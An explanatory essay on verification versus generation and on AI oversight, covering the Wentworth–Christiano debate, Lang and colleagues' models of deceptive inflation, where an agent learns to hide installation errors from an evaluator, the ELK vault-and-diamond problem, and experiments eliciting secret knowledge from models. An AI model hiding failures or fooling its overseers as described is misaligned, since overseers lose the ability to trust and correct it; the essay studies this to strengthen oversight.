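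Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, argues that knowing a fact is one way of being familiar with part of reality, much as you can be familiar with a city, a colour or a person. This reverses the usual attempt to explain familiarity in terms of knowing facts. Familiarity comes in degrees, and it normally brings some ability to deal with the thing, such as recognising a colour when you see it again.

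Whichever side is right, knowing that something meets the criterion, K∃xφ(x), differs from knowing which thing does, ∃xKφ(x). Both formulas use only the K of knowing that, so even a strict reductionist has to distinguish them. A mistake like Alice's about Paperworld matters more in practice, because if the company knows that compound X works but also wrongly believes that compound Y works, it may give patients Y.

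### Recognising without defining

A person can know what would count as success without being able to put it into words. Someone who can pick out photographs of buses has this knowledge as an ability. An old puzzle about definitions seems to show that such a person could never learn anything from a correct definition.

The paradox of analysis, which Langford named in a 1942 essay on G. E. Moore, is that a definition seemingly can't be both correct and informative. For example, if the definition "a brother is a male sibling" is correct, it seems that "male sibling" must mean the same as "brother", so the definition tells us only that a brother is a brother. If it tells us something more, the two expressions can't mean quite the same, and the definition is wrong.

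Some philosophers answer this by accepting that correct definitions are uninformative, and others, following W. V. Quine, give up analysing concepts altogether. A simpler answer is that being able to apply a word is different from knowing a rule that describes how you apply it. Someone who can recognise a bus may never have considered whether "a large road vehicle that carries passengers" is a good definition. They can test it against examples, and a coach-sized limousine might persuade them that it is too broad. They would then have learned something about the definition, even though they could already tell that the limousine wasn't a bus.

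So a specifier who can't define success may still be able to check a definition that someone else, or an AI system, proposes. The check is only as good as their ability to recognise cases. They will accept a definition that is wrong about a vehicle they would misjudge if it is right about every other vehicle they can think of.

### "Bring me what I want"

A woman who wants a painkiller asks a household robot to bring her what she wants from the kitchen. She has in mind the white bottle on the shelf, which she thinks contains painkillers, but it contains sleeping pills. The painkillers are in a drawer.

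Her request, read de dicto (as a description), is for whatever fits the words "what I want", so the robot should bring the tablets from the drawer. The same request, read de re (as being about a particular thing), is for the white bottle. The robot can satisfy either reading without satisfying the other.

The de dicto and de re readings again differ in the order of the symbols. Let W mean "she wants it to be the case that", R(x) mean "she receives x", and φ(x) mean "x is a painkiller". The de dicto reading is W∃x(φ(x) ∧ R(x)). The de re reading is ∃xWR(x), which means that she wants to receive some particular thing. She would surely prefer the de dicto reading here. But if she had asked for her grandmother's gold ring and the ring turned out to be brass, she would probably still want that ring and not a gold one.

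The two readings also differ in how easily she can tell whether the robot has succeeded. She can see whether it brought the white bottle, but she can't see what the tablets are. Similarly, a company might point to compound X because it thinks X prevents dementia. A chemist can confirm that the system has made compound X, but nobody can yet confirm that it has made something that prevents dementia. The company's ratings would reward compound X on either reading.

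A learner can pursue the goal it was given and still bring the wrong thing. Suppose an assistant tries to bring whatever its owner wants, but wrongly thinks she prefers apples to oranges. It will bring apples until she corrects it. An assistant whose goal is to bring apples will do the same at first, but will continue after she corrects it. She can tell the two apart by how they respond to her correction, but she can only correct them because she notices that she has an apple.

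The forum post *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* raises the related problem of values that refer to the person who holds them. If a developer copies someone's goal "I am warm" into a machine, "I" refers to the machine. A commenter replied that this isn't a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals by watching what they do.

### What each kind of knowledge lets you do

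You can state a request if you know what would count as success. The dementia company knows this, but it doesn't know whether any compound meets its criterion. If the system reports that none does, the company can't tell whether the search failed or no such compound exists.

Knowing that something meets the criterion makes it reasonable to keep searching for it. For example, 2^90 leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, but would leave remainder 1 if 91 were prime. You can therefore reject any report that 91 has no factors besides 1 and itself, and if 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, it makes sense to keep trying. This test doesn't always reveal that a number has other factors. The number 341 passes it, because 2^340 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341, yet 341 is 11 × 31.

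To accept a delivery, you have to know that it meets the criterion, but you don't always have to know what was delivered. You could reasonably pay the mathematician for the sealed envelope before opening it.

To use a result, you usually need to know which thing it is, in a form that suits the use. Wang notes that researchers saw this in the early days of AI. A robot that has to contact someone needs to know what the person's email address is, or else where to look or whom to ask. Knowing that the person has an address is not enough to send a message. *Socratic Epistemology*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of Hintikka's essays, quotes his more general claim that to use my knowledge, "I must know which possibilities it rules out".

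A patient can take the pill in her hand knowing only that it works, but the factory needs the formula to make it. If the thirty-year trial succeeds but nobody recorded what was in the pills, the company will know that it got what it asked for but won't be able to make any more.

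## Is checking a result easier than producing it?

A company has to check a compound before accepting it, so buying one only makes sense if the check costs less than developing a compound itself. Many AI researchers expect checking a result to be easier than producing it in most fields. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of Sudoku. A solver has to try many numbers against the rules, whereas a checker only has to look once at each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Wei also mentions a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

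If checking a result is generally easier than producing it, people can hand AI systems work they could not do themselves and keep only the good results. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks checking is easier mainly for tasks that were selected for being easy to check. He has argued about this for years with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons.

### Problems in NP

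Computer scientists make this idea precise with yes-or-no questions, such as whether some of the numbers 8, 15, 23 and 42 add up to 57. The answer is yes, and the pair 15 and 42 is a certificate, meaning extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. A list of 100 numbers has 2^100 possible selections, about 10^30. Nobody knows a quick method that works for every such list when the numbers are long, but anyone given the right selection can confirm it with at most 99 additions.

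A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, concludes more generally that checking an answer need never be harder than finding it, provided the checker may choose what counts as a certificate.

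Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Factoring is the usual example. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking their answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible with known methods. Even if P and NP are different, there might still be a quick way to factor numbers that nobody has found.

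### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that NP, by definition, contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. Someone who concludes from NP that checking is easier than producing has therefore only considered cases where checking is easy.

His counterexample is a request for a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes. Such a program is easy to write, since it can just print "hello" and stop, but no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

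Alan Turing's proof of this supposes that some program, H, can determine whether any given program halts on any given input. We could then write another program, D, which takes the code of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when its input is its own code. D runs forever if H outputs yes, and halts if H outputs no. When we run D on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

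Several readers pointed out that the comparison is somewhat uneven. The writer chooses one program to produce, while the checker has to deal with every program anyone could write. Both can see that a program halts if it has no loops and never calls itself. But a specifier who delegates a task doesn't choose the result they receive, so the checker's harder position is at least realistic.

### The factors of 10,403

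One reader suggested an example in which checking a result is harder than producing it, though neither is impossible. A semiprime is a product of two primes. If you multiply the primes 101 and 103 to get 10,403, you know the result is a semiprime because of how you made it. Someone who receives only the number 10,403 has to look for factors. If they try the primes in order, they fail with the 25 primes from 2 to 97 before succeeding with 101. The other factor, 103, must also be prime, because any smaller prime that divided it would have divided 10,403 too. They might instead notice that 10,403 is 102² − 1, which gives the factors immediately, but this shortcut works only because the two primes are close together.

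For a product of two 1000-digit primes, the same search could require trying more than 10^990 primes. Better methods exist, but none is practical for such a number. A remainder test like the one for 91 would quickly show that the number isn't prime, but not whether it has two prime factors or three.

The supplier can remove the difficulty by sending the factors with the number. The checker then multiplies them and tests whether each is prime, and as Cook notes, testing for primality is more efficient than factoring. The supplier has to keep the factors from the start, though, because a certificate that takes almost no effort to produce during the work can be infeasible to produce afterwards. Kalai's method in *Generating Random Factored Numbers, Easily*, for example, builds a random number and its prime factorisation together, because nobody knows an efficient way to factor a number after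 choosing it.

| Task | What the checker receives | Producing it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor a given very large semiprime | The two factors | Practically impossible | Easy |
| Make a very large semiprime | The number alone | Easy | Practically impossible |
| Make a very large semiprime | The number and its factors | Easy | Easy |
| Write a program that halts | The program alone | Easy | Impossible in general |
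| Write a program that halts | The program and the number of steps it takes | Easy for a short program that stops quickly | Takes as long as running the program |

Cook's example and the semiprime example use the same arithmetic but seem to support opposite conclusions. As another reader complained, "generate" can mean finding a solution to a problem someone gives you, or inventing a problem to fit a solution you already have. Delegated work usually includes some of each. A client who orders a program sets the problem, but the supplier decides how to write the code that the client then has to check.

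### Sending unclear work back

In the comments under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Christiano replied that people's intuition that checking is easier comes mostly from ordinary life, not from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into committing it. He thought Wentworth had shown only that borderline cases can be hard to judge. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but you can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if you can't tell whether a program you're sent halts, you can ask for another one.

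A good answer to the objection from the halting problem is that a checker doesn't have to classify every program. A reply to the forum post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes a checker that labels some code secure and some insecure, and returns any code it is uncertain about for improvement. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also denies that the halting result makes formal software verification pointless.

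The same distinction applies to AI systems. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. They conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that developers could build provably aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. A model built that way might not be useful, just as a client who sends back everything unclear may end up with nothing useful.

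Wentworth replied to Christiano that the supplier may be an adversary. Someone trying to fool a checker looks for results that seem clear but are wrong, and the checker won't send those back. He added that people find reviewing papers easy only because they don't have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. He argued that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation, even if much of the fraud gets through. That seems right when a supplier has something to lose and the client can survive being cheated once, but it is much less reassuring when a single undetected failure would be irreversible.

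### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether software is secure, because a defender has to search everywhere for a weakness that an attacker can hide in one place. But once somebody points out the weakness, it is usually easy to confirm, and other AI systems could do the searching. Jan Leike makes the same argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a large body of code, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real if a second model points to it.

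A reader replied that confirming "here is a problem" is much easier than confirming "there are no problems". An owner who has fixed every vulnerability an AI agent reported still has to confirm that no others remain.

Suppose a lock takes a 100-bit password, and you want to know whether any password other than the owner's opens it. If one does, that password is a certificate for the "yes" answer, because you can type it in and see the lock open. If none does, you can't confirm this by typing in any single password, and there are about 10^30 to try. Most computer scientists expect that for some questions in NP, the "no" answers have no short certificates of any kind. This conjecture, that NP differs from a class called co-NP, is also unproved.

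If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate that a machine can check. But whatever certificates we adopt for programs that run forever, some of those programs will not have one. If they all did, you could decide whether any given program halts by going through all possible certificates of both kinds until one passed, and Turing showed that no method can decide this for every program.

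A particular program may still have a short proof that it contains no flaw of some specified kind, and a machine can check such proofs. Without a proof, how reassuring it is to search and find nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose half of delivered programs have a serious flaw, and a reviewer finds the flaw nine times out of ten when there is one. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the program is flawed falls from 50% to about 9%. But if the supplier knew where the reviewer would look and hid every flaw somewhere else, the chance stays at 50%.

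Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that if such cases were common, people would mostly fail to notice them and would have trouble verifying one they were shown, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. He also suggested that unreliable juries show that ordinary people often can't follow a lawyer who correctly points out the error in another lawyer's case. Another commenter doubted this, since jurors may instead misunderstand or ignore the legal standard.

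Christiano thought people could look for less extreme cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. They could also look for cases that can be settled independently. If Alice says she has found a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the system. He had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

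Christiano's argument is stronger for software, because a successful break-in convinces even people who can't read the code. A critic who thinks the dementia compound will fail in year thirty can't demonstrate that failure in the same way, so Wentworth's worry about unnoticed failures still applies to the compound.

### Refrigerators and air conditioners

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his differences with Christiano to how easy each of them thinks checking is. He expected that if he researched a random thing he had bought for his house, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would find it was worse than it could have been in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to remove defects that buyers don't notice. He and Christiano had earlier argued about single-hose portable air conditioners.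 These blow hot air out of the building, which draws warm air in from outside through gaps, but the buyer mainly feels the cold air from the front.

Wentworth expects alignment research by AI systems to be bad in similar ways, because the people who order it don't know what to pay attention to. He says Christiano expects AI to go well mostly because people will delegate alignment work to it. Wentworth thinks this makes sense only if checking is generally easy, and he puts approximately zero probability on Christiano being basically right about that. He still sees a significant chance that outsourcing most alignment work would succeed.

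Some readers thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano by replacing "checking is easier than producing" with "checking is easy". You can tell that a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. A defect in a refrigerator can be hard to find, but building a refrigerator yourself would be harder still. Wentworth replied that a single property is enough to block delegation if it is both necessary for safety and hard to check, even when a system passes many easy tests. One of his examples was whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people.

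The two claims matter for different decisions. If checking a result is easier than producing it, delegating the task may be worthwhile. But to decide whether to accept the result, you need to be able to check it well enough, however hard it was to produce.

Checking a result can also be hard because it requires specifying what counts as a good result. In Wentworth's example, a contractor sends him a large piece of code, and he wants to know whether it does what he wants and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle check both, but he says that expressing what he wants in their language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and often he doesn't understand what he wants well enough to express it. The problem is worse when he tries to choose the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. Even a mathematical proof that one model was best wouldn't help,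 because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

A commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a hard problem in the complexity-theory sense, because nobody has formulated it as a computational problem. If you could write a quick program that scored each refrigerator correctly, you could run it on all of them and pick the best. This seems right, and it limits how much the concept of NP can clarify the dispute. The dementia company at least has a clear criterion, but its supplier can't provide a certificate with the compound that would let a program confirm a lower rate of dementia thirty years later. Checking that requires a clinical trial, which could easily take longer than designing the compound.

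### Yudkowsky's claim about decisive outputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, made a stronger claim in "AGI Ruin" (2022). He was discussing "pivotal acts", actions decisive enough to stop anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. He claimed that if an AI output could accomplish one, people could not check it before using it. He reasoned that such an output would be valuable because the AI had worked out something about the world that people didn't know, so they couldn't use their own knowledge to foresee all of the output's effects. He thought that if people could fully understand the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that area.

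Christiano replied the same month in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He called the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and said it didn't fit practical experience of research and development, where he thought checking was much easier than producing in almost every field. He included contributions to alignment research among the outputs people might be able to check. He also disliked the whole idea of pivotal acts.

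Factoring shows that you can sometimes check an answer you could never have found, so an AI's output isn't uncheckable just because the AI knows more than you. But Yudkowsky was concerned with a plan's consequences in the real world, and plans don't come with a proof of their consequences that people can check. Christiano's evidence is also limited, because in most research people can run an experiment, repeat it if it fails, and assume that their colleagues aren't trying to deceive them. Yudkowsky would be wrong if people could check even one decisive output, and he didn't prove that no such output exists.

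Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how often the properties people care about are hard to check, and how often a flaw stays hard to confirm after somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth thinks his side is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of effort, because someone would have to investigate many products and pieces of work in depth. Very little of the disagreement is mathematical. The halting theorem and Kosoy's argument about certificates are both proved, and they are compatible because they concern different tasks. Nobody knows whether P equals NP, but Wentworth puts the chance at only 10 to 15%, so he too expects some solutions to be much easier to check than to find.

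## What does a system learn when its evaluator cannot see the whole result?

When an evaluator overlooks a defect in an AI system's work, the mistake also affects the system's later work, because training makes whatever earned high ratings more common. If work with a concealed defect earns higher ratings than honest work, the system will conceal more defects, even if the evaluator gave every rating sincerely.

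Researchers use the term "partial observability" for cases where the evaluator sees only part of what the system did. For example, an agent that sets up a computer may run hundreds of commands, while the user reads a short log at the end.

### Reading a clean record

Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two systems for the same task. System A completes the task 70% of the time and shows an error whenever it fails. System B completes it 50% of the time and never shows an error. In 100 records from each system, the evaluator finds no error in 70 of A's and all 100 of B's. If she assumes that no error means success, she rates A at 70% and B at 100%, and chooses the worse system.

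Another evaluator knows that B hides its failures, so he learns nothing from B's clean record. He rates B at 0.5, its actual success rate, and chooses A. He has the same records as the first evaluator, but he chooses correctly because he knows how B produced its records.

An evaluator can discount all clean records and still rate the less successful system higher. Suppose someone shuffles the 200 records so that she can't tell which system produced which. Of the 170 clean records, 120 are successes, 70 from A and 50 from B. The best she can do is rate each clean record at 120/170, or about 0.71, and each error at 0. Her ratings are right on average, but A's records average 0.49 and B's average 0.71. Giving clean records less credit would lower both averages in the same proportion, so B would stay ahead unless she gave them no credit at all.

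Training on ratings similarly compares different ways one system could behave. If hiding errors earns a higher average rating than showing them, training favours hiding them.

### How beliefs become scores

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical model of this. Let s be everything that happens during a task. The true return, G(s), measures how good s is by the evaluator's own standards, and is the sum of the rewards at each step. The evaluator doesn't see s. She sees an observation o, such as a log file, and B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. The value she expects is then

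V(o) = the sum, over every possible s, of B(s | o) × G(s)

When she compares two logs, she tends to prefer the one with the higher V, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice. Lang and colleagues consider this an optimistic assumption, because real people are less consistent.

The standard training recipe ignores B and fits scores to the evaluator's choices as though she had seen everything. If each s always produces the same log, then with enough comparisons the score for s converges to V for that log, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Lang and colleagues call this score G_obs and its average for a given behaviour J_obs. Training looks for the behaviour with the highest J_obs, but the evaluator would have wanted the one with the highest J, the average of G. Since G affects the scores only through what she believes happened, the system learns to produce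 logs that she takes as signs of good work.

J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and how its environment responds, and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. The evaluator who knew B's habit met these conditions and could have rated B correctly without looking at any records. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Such knowledge is especially hard to get during training, when the system's habits keep changing.

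### Hiding failures

In one example, an agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software for running calculations on the card. The evaluator reads the log. The agent can discard any error message by adding a few characters to the CUDA command. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped.

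Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11. A visible CUDA failure brings the total to −4, and a concealed one to −5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that when the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The three sensible behaviours compare as follows.

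| What the agent does | True average value (J) | Average value to the evaluator (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent does best by showing its errors, but training on the evaluator's ratings selects behaviour that hides them. A visible failure is worth −4 to her, while a log that mentions only the drivers is worth 1 − 6p, where p is the probability she gives to a concealed failure. Hiding gets the higher rating when p is below 5/6. If she didn't mind concealment in itself, a concealed failure would also be worth −4, and hiding would get the higher rating unless she was certain the agent had hidden a failure. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted.

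Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A behaviour meets their definition if it earns a higher J_obs than the truly best behaviour and also makes the evaluator overestimate its value by more on average. The definition doesn't require the system to intend to deceive anyone.

### Working to look good

A very suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure, she values that log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average, and she values it accurately. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because she rates a visible failure higher than a log she distrusts.

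Lang and colleagues say a behaviour exhibits overjustification if it is worth less than the truly best behaviour, but the evaluator underestimates its value by less. They compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor describing last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

They prove that when each s always produces the same log, these are the only two ways for training to go wrong in this model. The reason is simple bookkeeping. For any behaviour,

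J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training finds a behaviour with a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best one. Its overestimate minus its underestimate must then be larger than the best behaviour's. So its overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

The theorem describes the behaviour that scores highest given unlimited comparisons. It doesn't determine how often systems in use hide their failures. That depends on what their evaluators see and how well training finds behaviours that exploit the evaluators' limited view.

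### When ratings reveal the goal

The standard recipe makes an avoidable mistake by assuming that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues study a learner that instead knows exactly what she saw and believed. It can sometimes work backwards from her ratings to G, but two sets of values will produce identical ratings if the differences between them cancel out under every belief she forms. Lang and colleagues call whatever remains undetermined for this reason the ambiguity.

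The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent was discarding error messages. The evaluator values each case at 11. If she thinks the two are equally likely when she sees that log, her ratings would be the same if she valued an ordinary success at 1 and a success with error messages discarded at 21, since the average would also be 11. A learner that inferred the second set of values would discard error messages every time. More ratings wouldn't correct it, because they would only give it the same average.

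In another of the paper's examples, the learner can resolve the ambiguity even though the evaluator again can't tell two cases apart. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in the log, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. But the values of the steps add up, so the learner can work out what Python is worth by comparing the evaluator's ratings of failed NumPy installations with and without Python. Adding this to the value of doing nothing gives the value of installing Python and stopping.

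Suppose that value is 1, that the evaluator rates the ambiguous log at 5.5, and that the learner knows she thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy is there. If x is the value of having both packages, then 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so x is 6. The learner needs to know her beliefs to work out x from her ratings.

In four small simulations, a learner that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour three times, and the standard recipe never did. In one of the three successes, the theory predicted that some ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also prove that without ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about G. In practice, though, someone has to find out what evaluators believe, and their beliefs differ from person to person and never cover every detail of a computer's state.

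Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore model the evaluator's beliefs about the features of a result that matter to her, such as whether a program does its job and whether it has a security vulnerability. In one of their examples, the evaluator misses a vulnerability in a program. The learner can't tell from her rating of that program how much she minds vulnerabilities, because she doesn't think it has one. But if she notices a vulnerability in another program that is otherwise just as good, the learner can work out how much she minds from the difference between the two ratings, and apply this to the vulnerability she missed.

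They also relax the requirement that the learner know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A model that "covers" the true one is enough, which roughly means that it can express the features she cares about and what she believed about them. They propose building such models from foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

This would help the dementia company, whose approvals and rejections could not distinguish compounds that work from compounds that only look promising. If the learner knew that the managers approved a compound because they expected an early gain in memory scores to last, it could infer that they want lasting gains. It would still have to predict which gains last, and the managers could not check its predictions. Similarly, a learner must itself detect the vulnerability that the evaluator missed before it can correct for the error.

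### The vault and the diamond

If the system has detected something the evaluator missed, the evaluator could ask about it, but it is difficult to train the system so that its answer reflects what it has detected. In their Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this a research problem of its own, usually known as ELK.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can judge whether the predicted video looks good. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve.

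The search could find a sequence of actions that keeps the diamond safe, but it could also find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted video would look equally good in each case. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but don't want to rely on them, because the system would then search for plans that fool all the cameras.

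To predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, the predictor has to take the tampering into account in its calculations. Information that the predictor uses but the video doesn't show is called latent knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered truthfully, people could reject bad plans without understanding how the tampering works.

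The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases where they aren't. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator uses the predictor's calculations to work out what is happening in the vault, then describes it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that.

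| What happens in the vault | What people would believe | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with an obviously fake picture | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

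The training data can include cases like the first three rows, where the two reporters agree, but not a correctly labelled case like the last row, because the people who write the labels would be fooled. Both reporters therefore fit the data perfectly, and the developers can't tell from good training results which one they have. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

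Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the data rules out the human simulator, not that training would always produce it. Translating may be complicated if the predictor doesn't represent the world in terms of diamonds and thieves, so the direct translator may not be the more natural outcome, even though the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

### Letting the thief write the labels

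One proposed fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the people watching the video. A trusted person operates the vault's machinery, tries to fool these observers, and then labels the case. If the operator swaps the diamond for a fake and the observers don't notice, the label is still "gone". A reporter that simulates the observers gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

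The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three different ones sees nothing wrong. But a reporter using only knowledge that people have could check for all one hundred and catch every trick an operator could devise.

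This reporter performs perfectly in training but isn't the direct translator. The vault's AI might later exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows, and a reporter that reasons only with human knowledge would answer that the diamond was safe. The operator could get help from AI assistants that teach people new science, but the problem remains wherever the vault's AI knows something the operator and assistants together do not. Christiano and colleagues argue that such a gap is plausible because training a system to predict well may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain its predictions.

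### Rewarding an early answer

Another proposal keeps the labels the same but penalises the reporter for relying on late parts of the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out events in some order and finishes with the video. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. A human simulator has to wait for the rest, because the screen that the thief put in front of the camera might tear an hour later, and people would then realise what had happened. Developers would also have to penalise the reporter for its own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

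Christiano and colleagues respond with a case in which a more careful thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera shows a permanent picture of the diamond, people are certain to believe it is safe, even though the thief may or may not take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe so. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter learns to answer "yes" even when the diamond will be stolen.

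Christiano and colleagues considered several more penalties, including one for complicated reporters and one for inconsistent answers across similar cases. They found a counterexample to each, though they admitted that some of these were far from watertight. They also held proposals to a strict standard, under which a proposal fails if it breaks down in any plausible case, however unlikely. That standard suits people who expect AI systems to become much more capable with little warning. It gives little indication of which reporter ordinary training would produce, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that some optimists expect honesty on easy questions to carry over to hard ones.

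At the time, Christiano put the chance that ELK could be solved to this standard at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Nearly three years later, Lang and colleagues still described ELK as unsolved.

### From early probes to secret-keeping models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the AI research group EleutherAI, observes that the most common way to find out what a language model knows is to ask it. Early experiments looked inside the model instead. In 2022, Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a pattern that tracks truth. Their method takes a statement and its negation, without a label for which is true, and looks for a pattern that gives them probabilities adding up to one.

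The results suggested that models often represent the right answer even when they don't give it. But the method alone can't distinguish the two reporters. A person who is 90% sure the diamond is in the vault is 10% sure it isn't, so a pattern that tracked what people believe would pass the same test.

Later researchers built models whose errors they controlled. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work from 2024 on "quirky" language models, in which simple probes (small programs that read a model's activations) recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. This was evidence that a model can give a false answer and still retain knowledge of the correct one. But the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check whether their probes worked.

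More recent experiments use models that conceal what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model writes replies that suit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. A second language model, the auditor, has to guess the secret using various techniques, some of which read the first model's activations. The most effective techniques in all three settings don't read activations but supply the opening words of the model's reply, and the model reveals the secret as it continues.

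So an outsider can sometimes get at hidden knowledge with little effort and without any theory of how the model stores it. That is encouraging where the model has learned to deny something it would otherwise reveal. The trick may not work on a human simulator, which isn't suppressing a true answer. Given the opening words "The diamond is", it might continue with what people would believe.

*MechELK* (2026) locates the activations that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, then intervenes on them to test whether they affect the model's behaviour or merely correlate with the answer. It then adjusts the activations to bring the knowledge out, without changing the model's weights. The paper reports that the method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The causal test improves on a probe that only finds correlations. But the researchers had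 to know the right answer to count the model's answer as wrong, so the 78.3% rate may not hold in cases where nobody knows the right answer.

*Split Personality Training* tries to avoid depending on an outside program to interpret the model's activations. It trains a second persona inside the same model, which has direct access to the model's internal states and reports what the model knows. This persona is a kind of reporter, so the question about the vault applies to it too. If its training examples come only from cases that people can judge, they are consistent with both a persona that reports what people believe and one that reports what the model knows.

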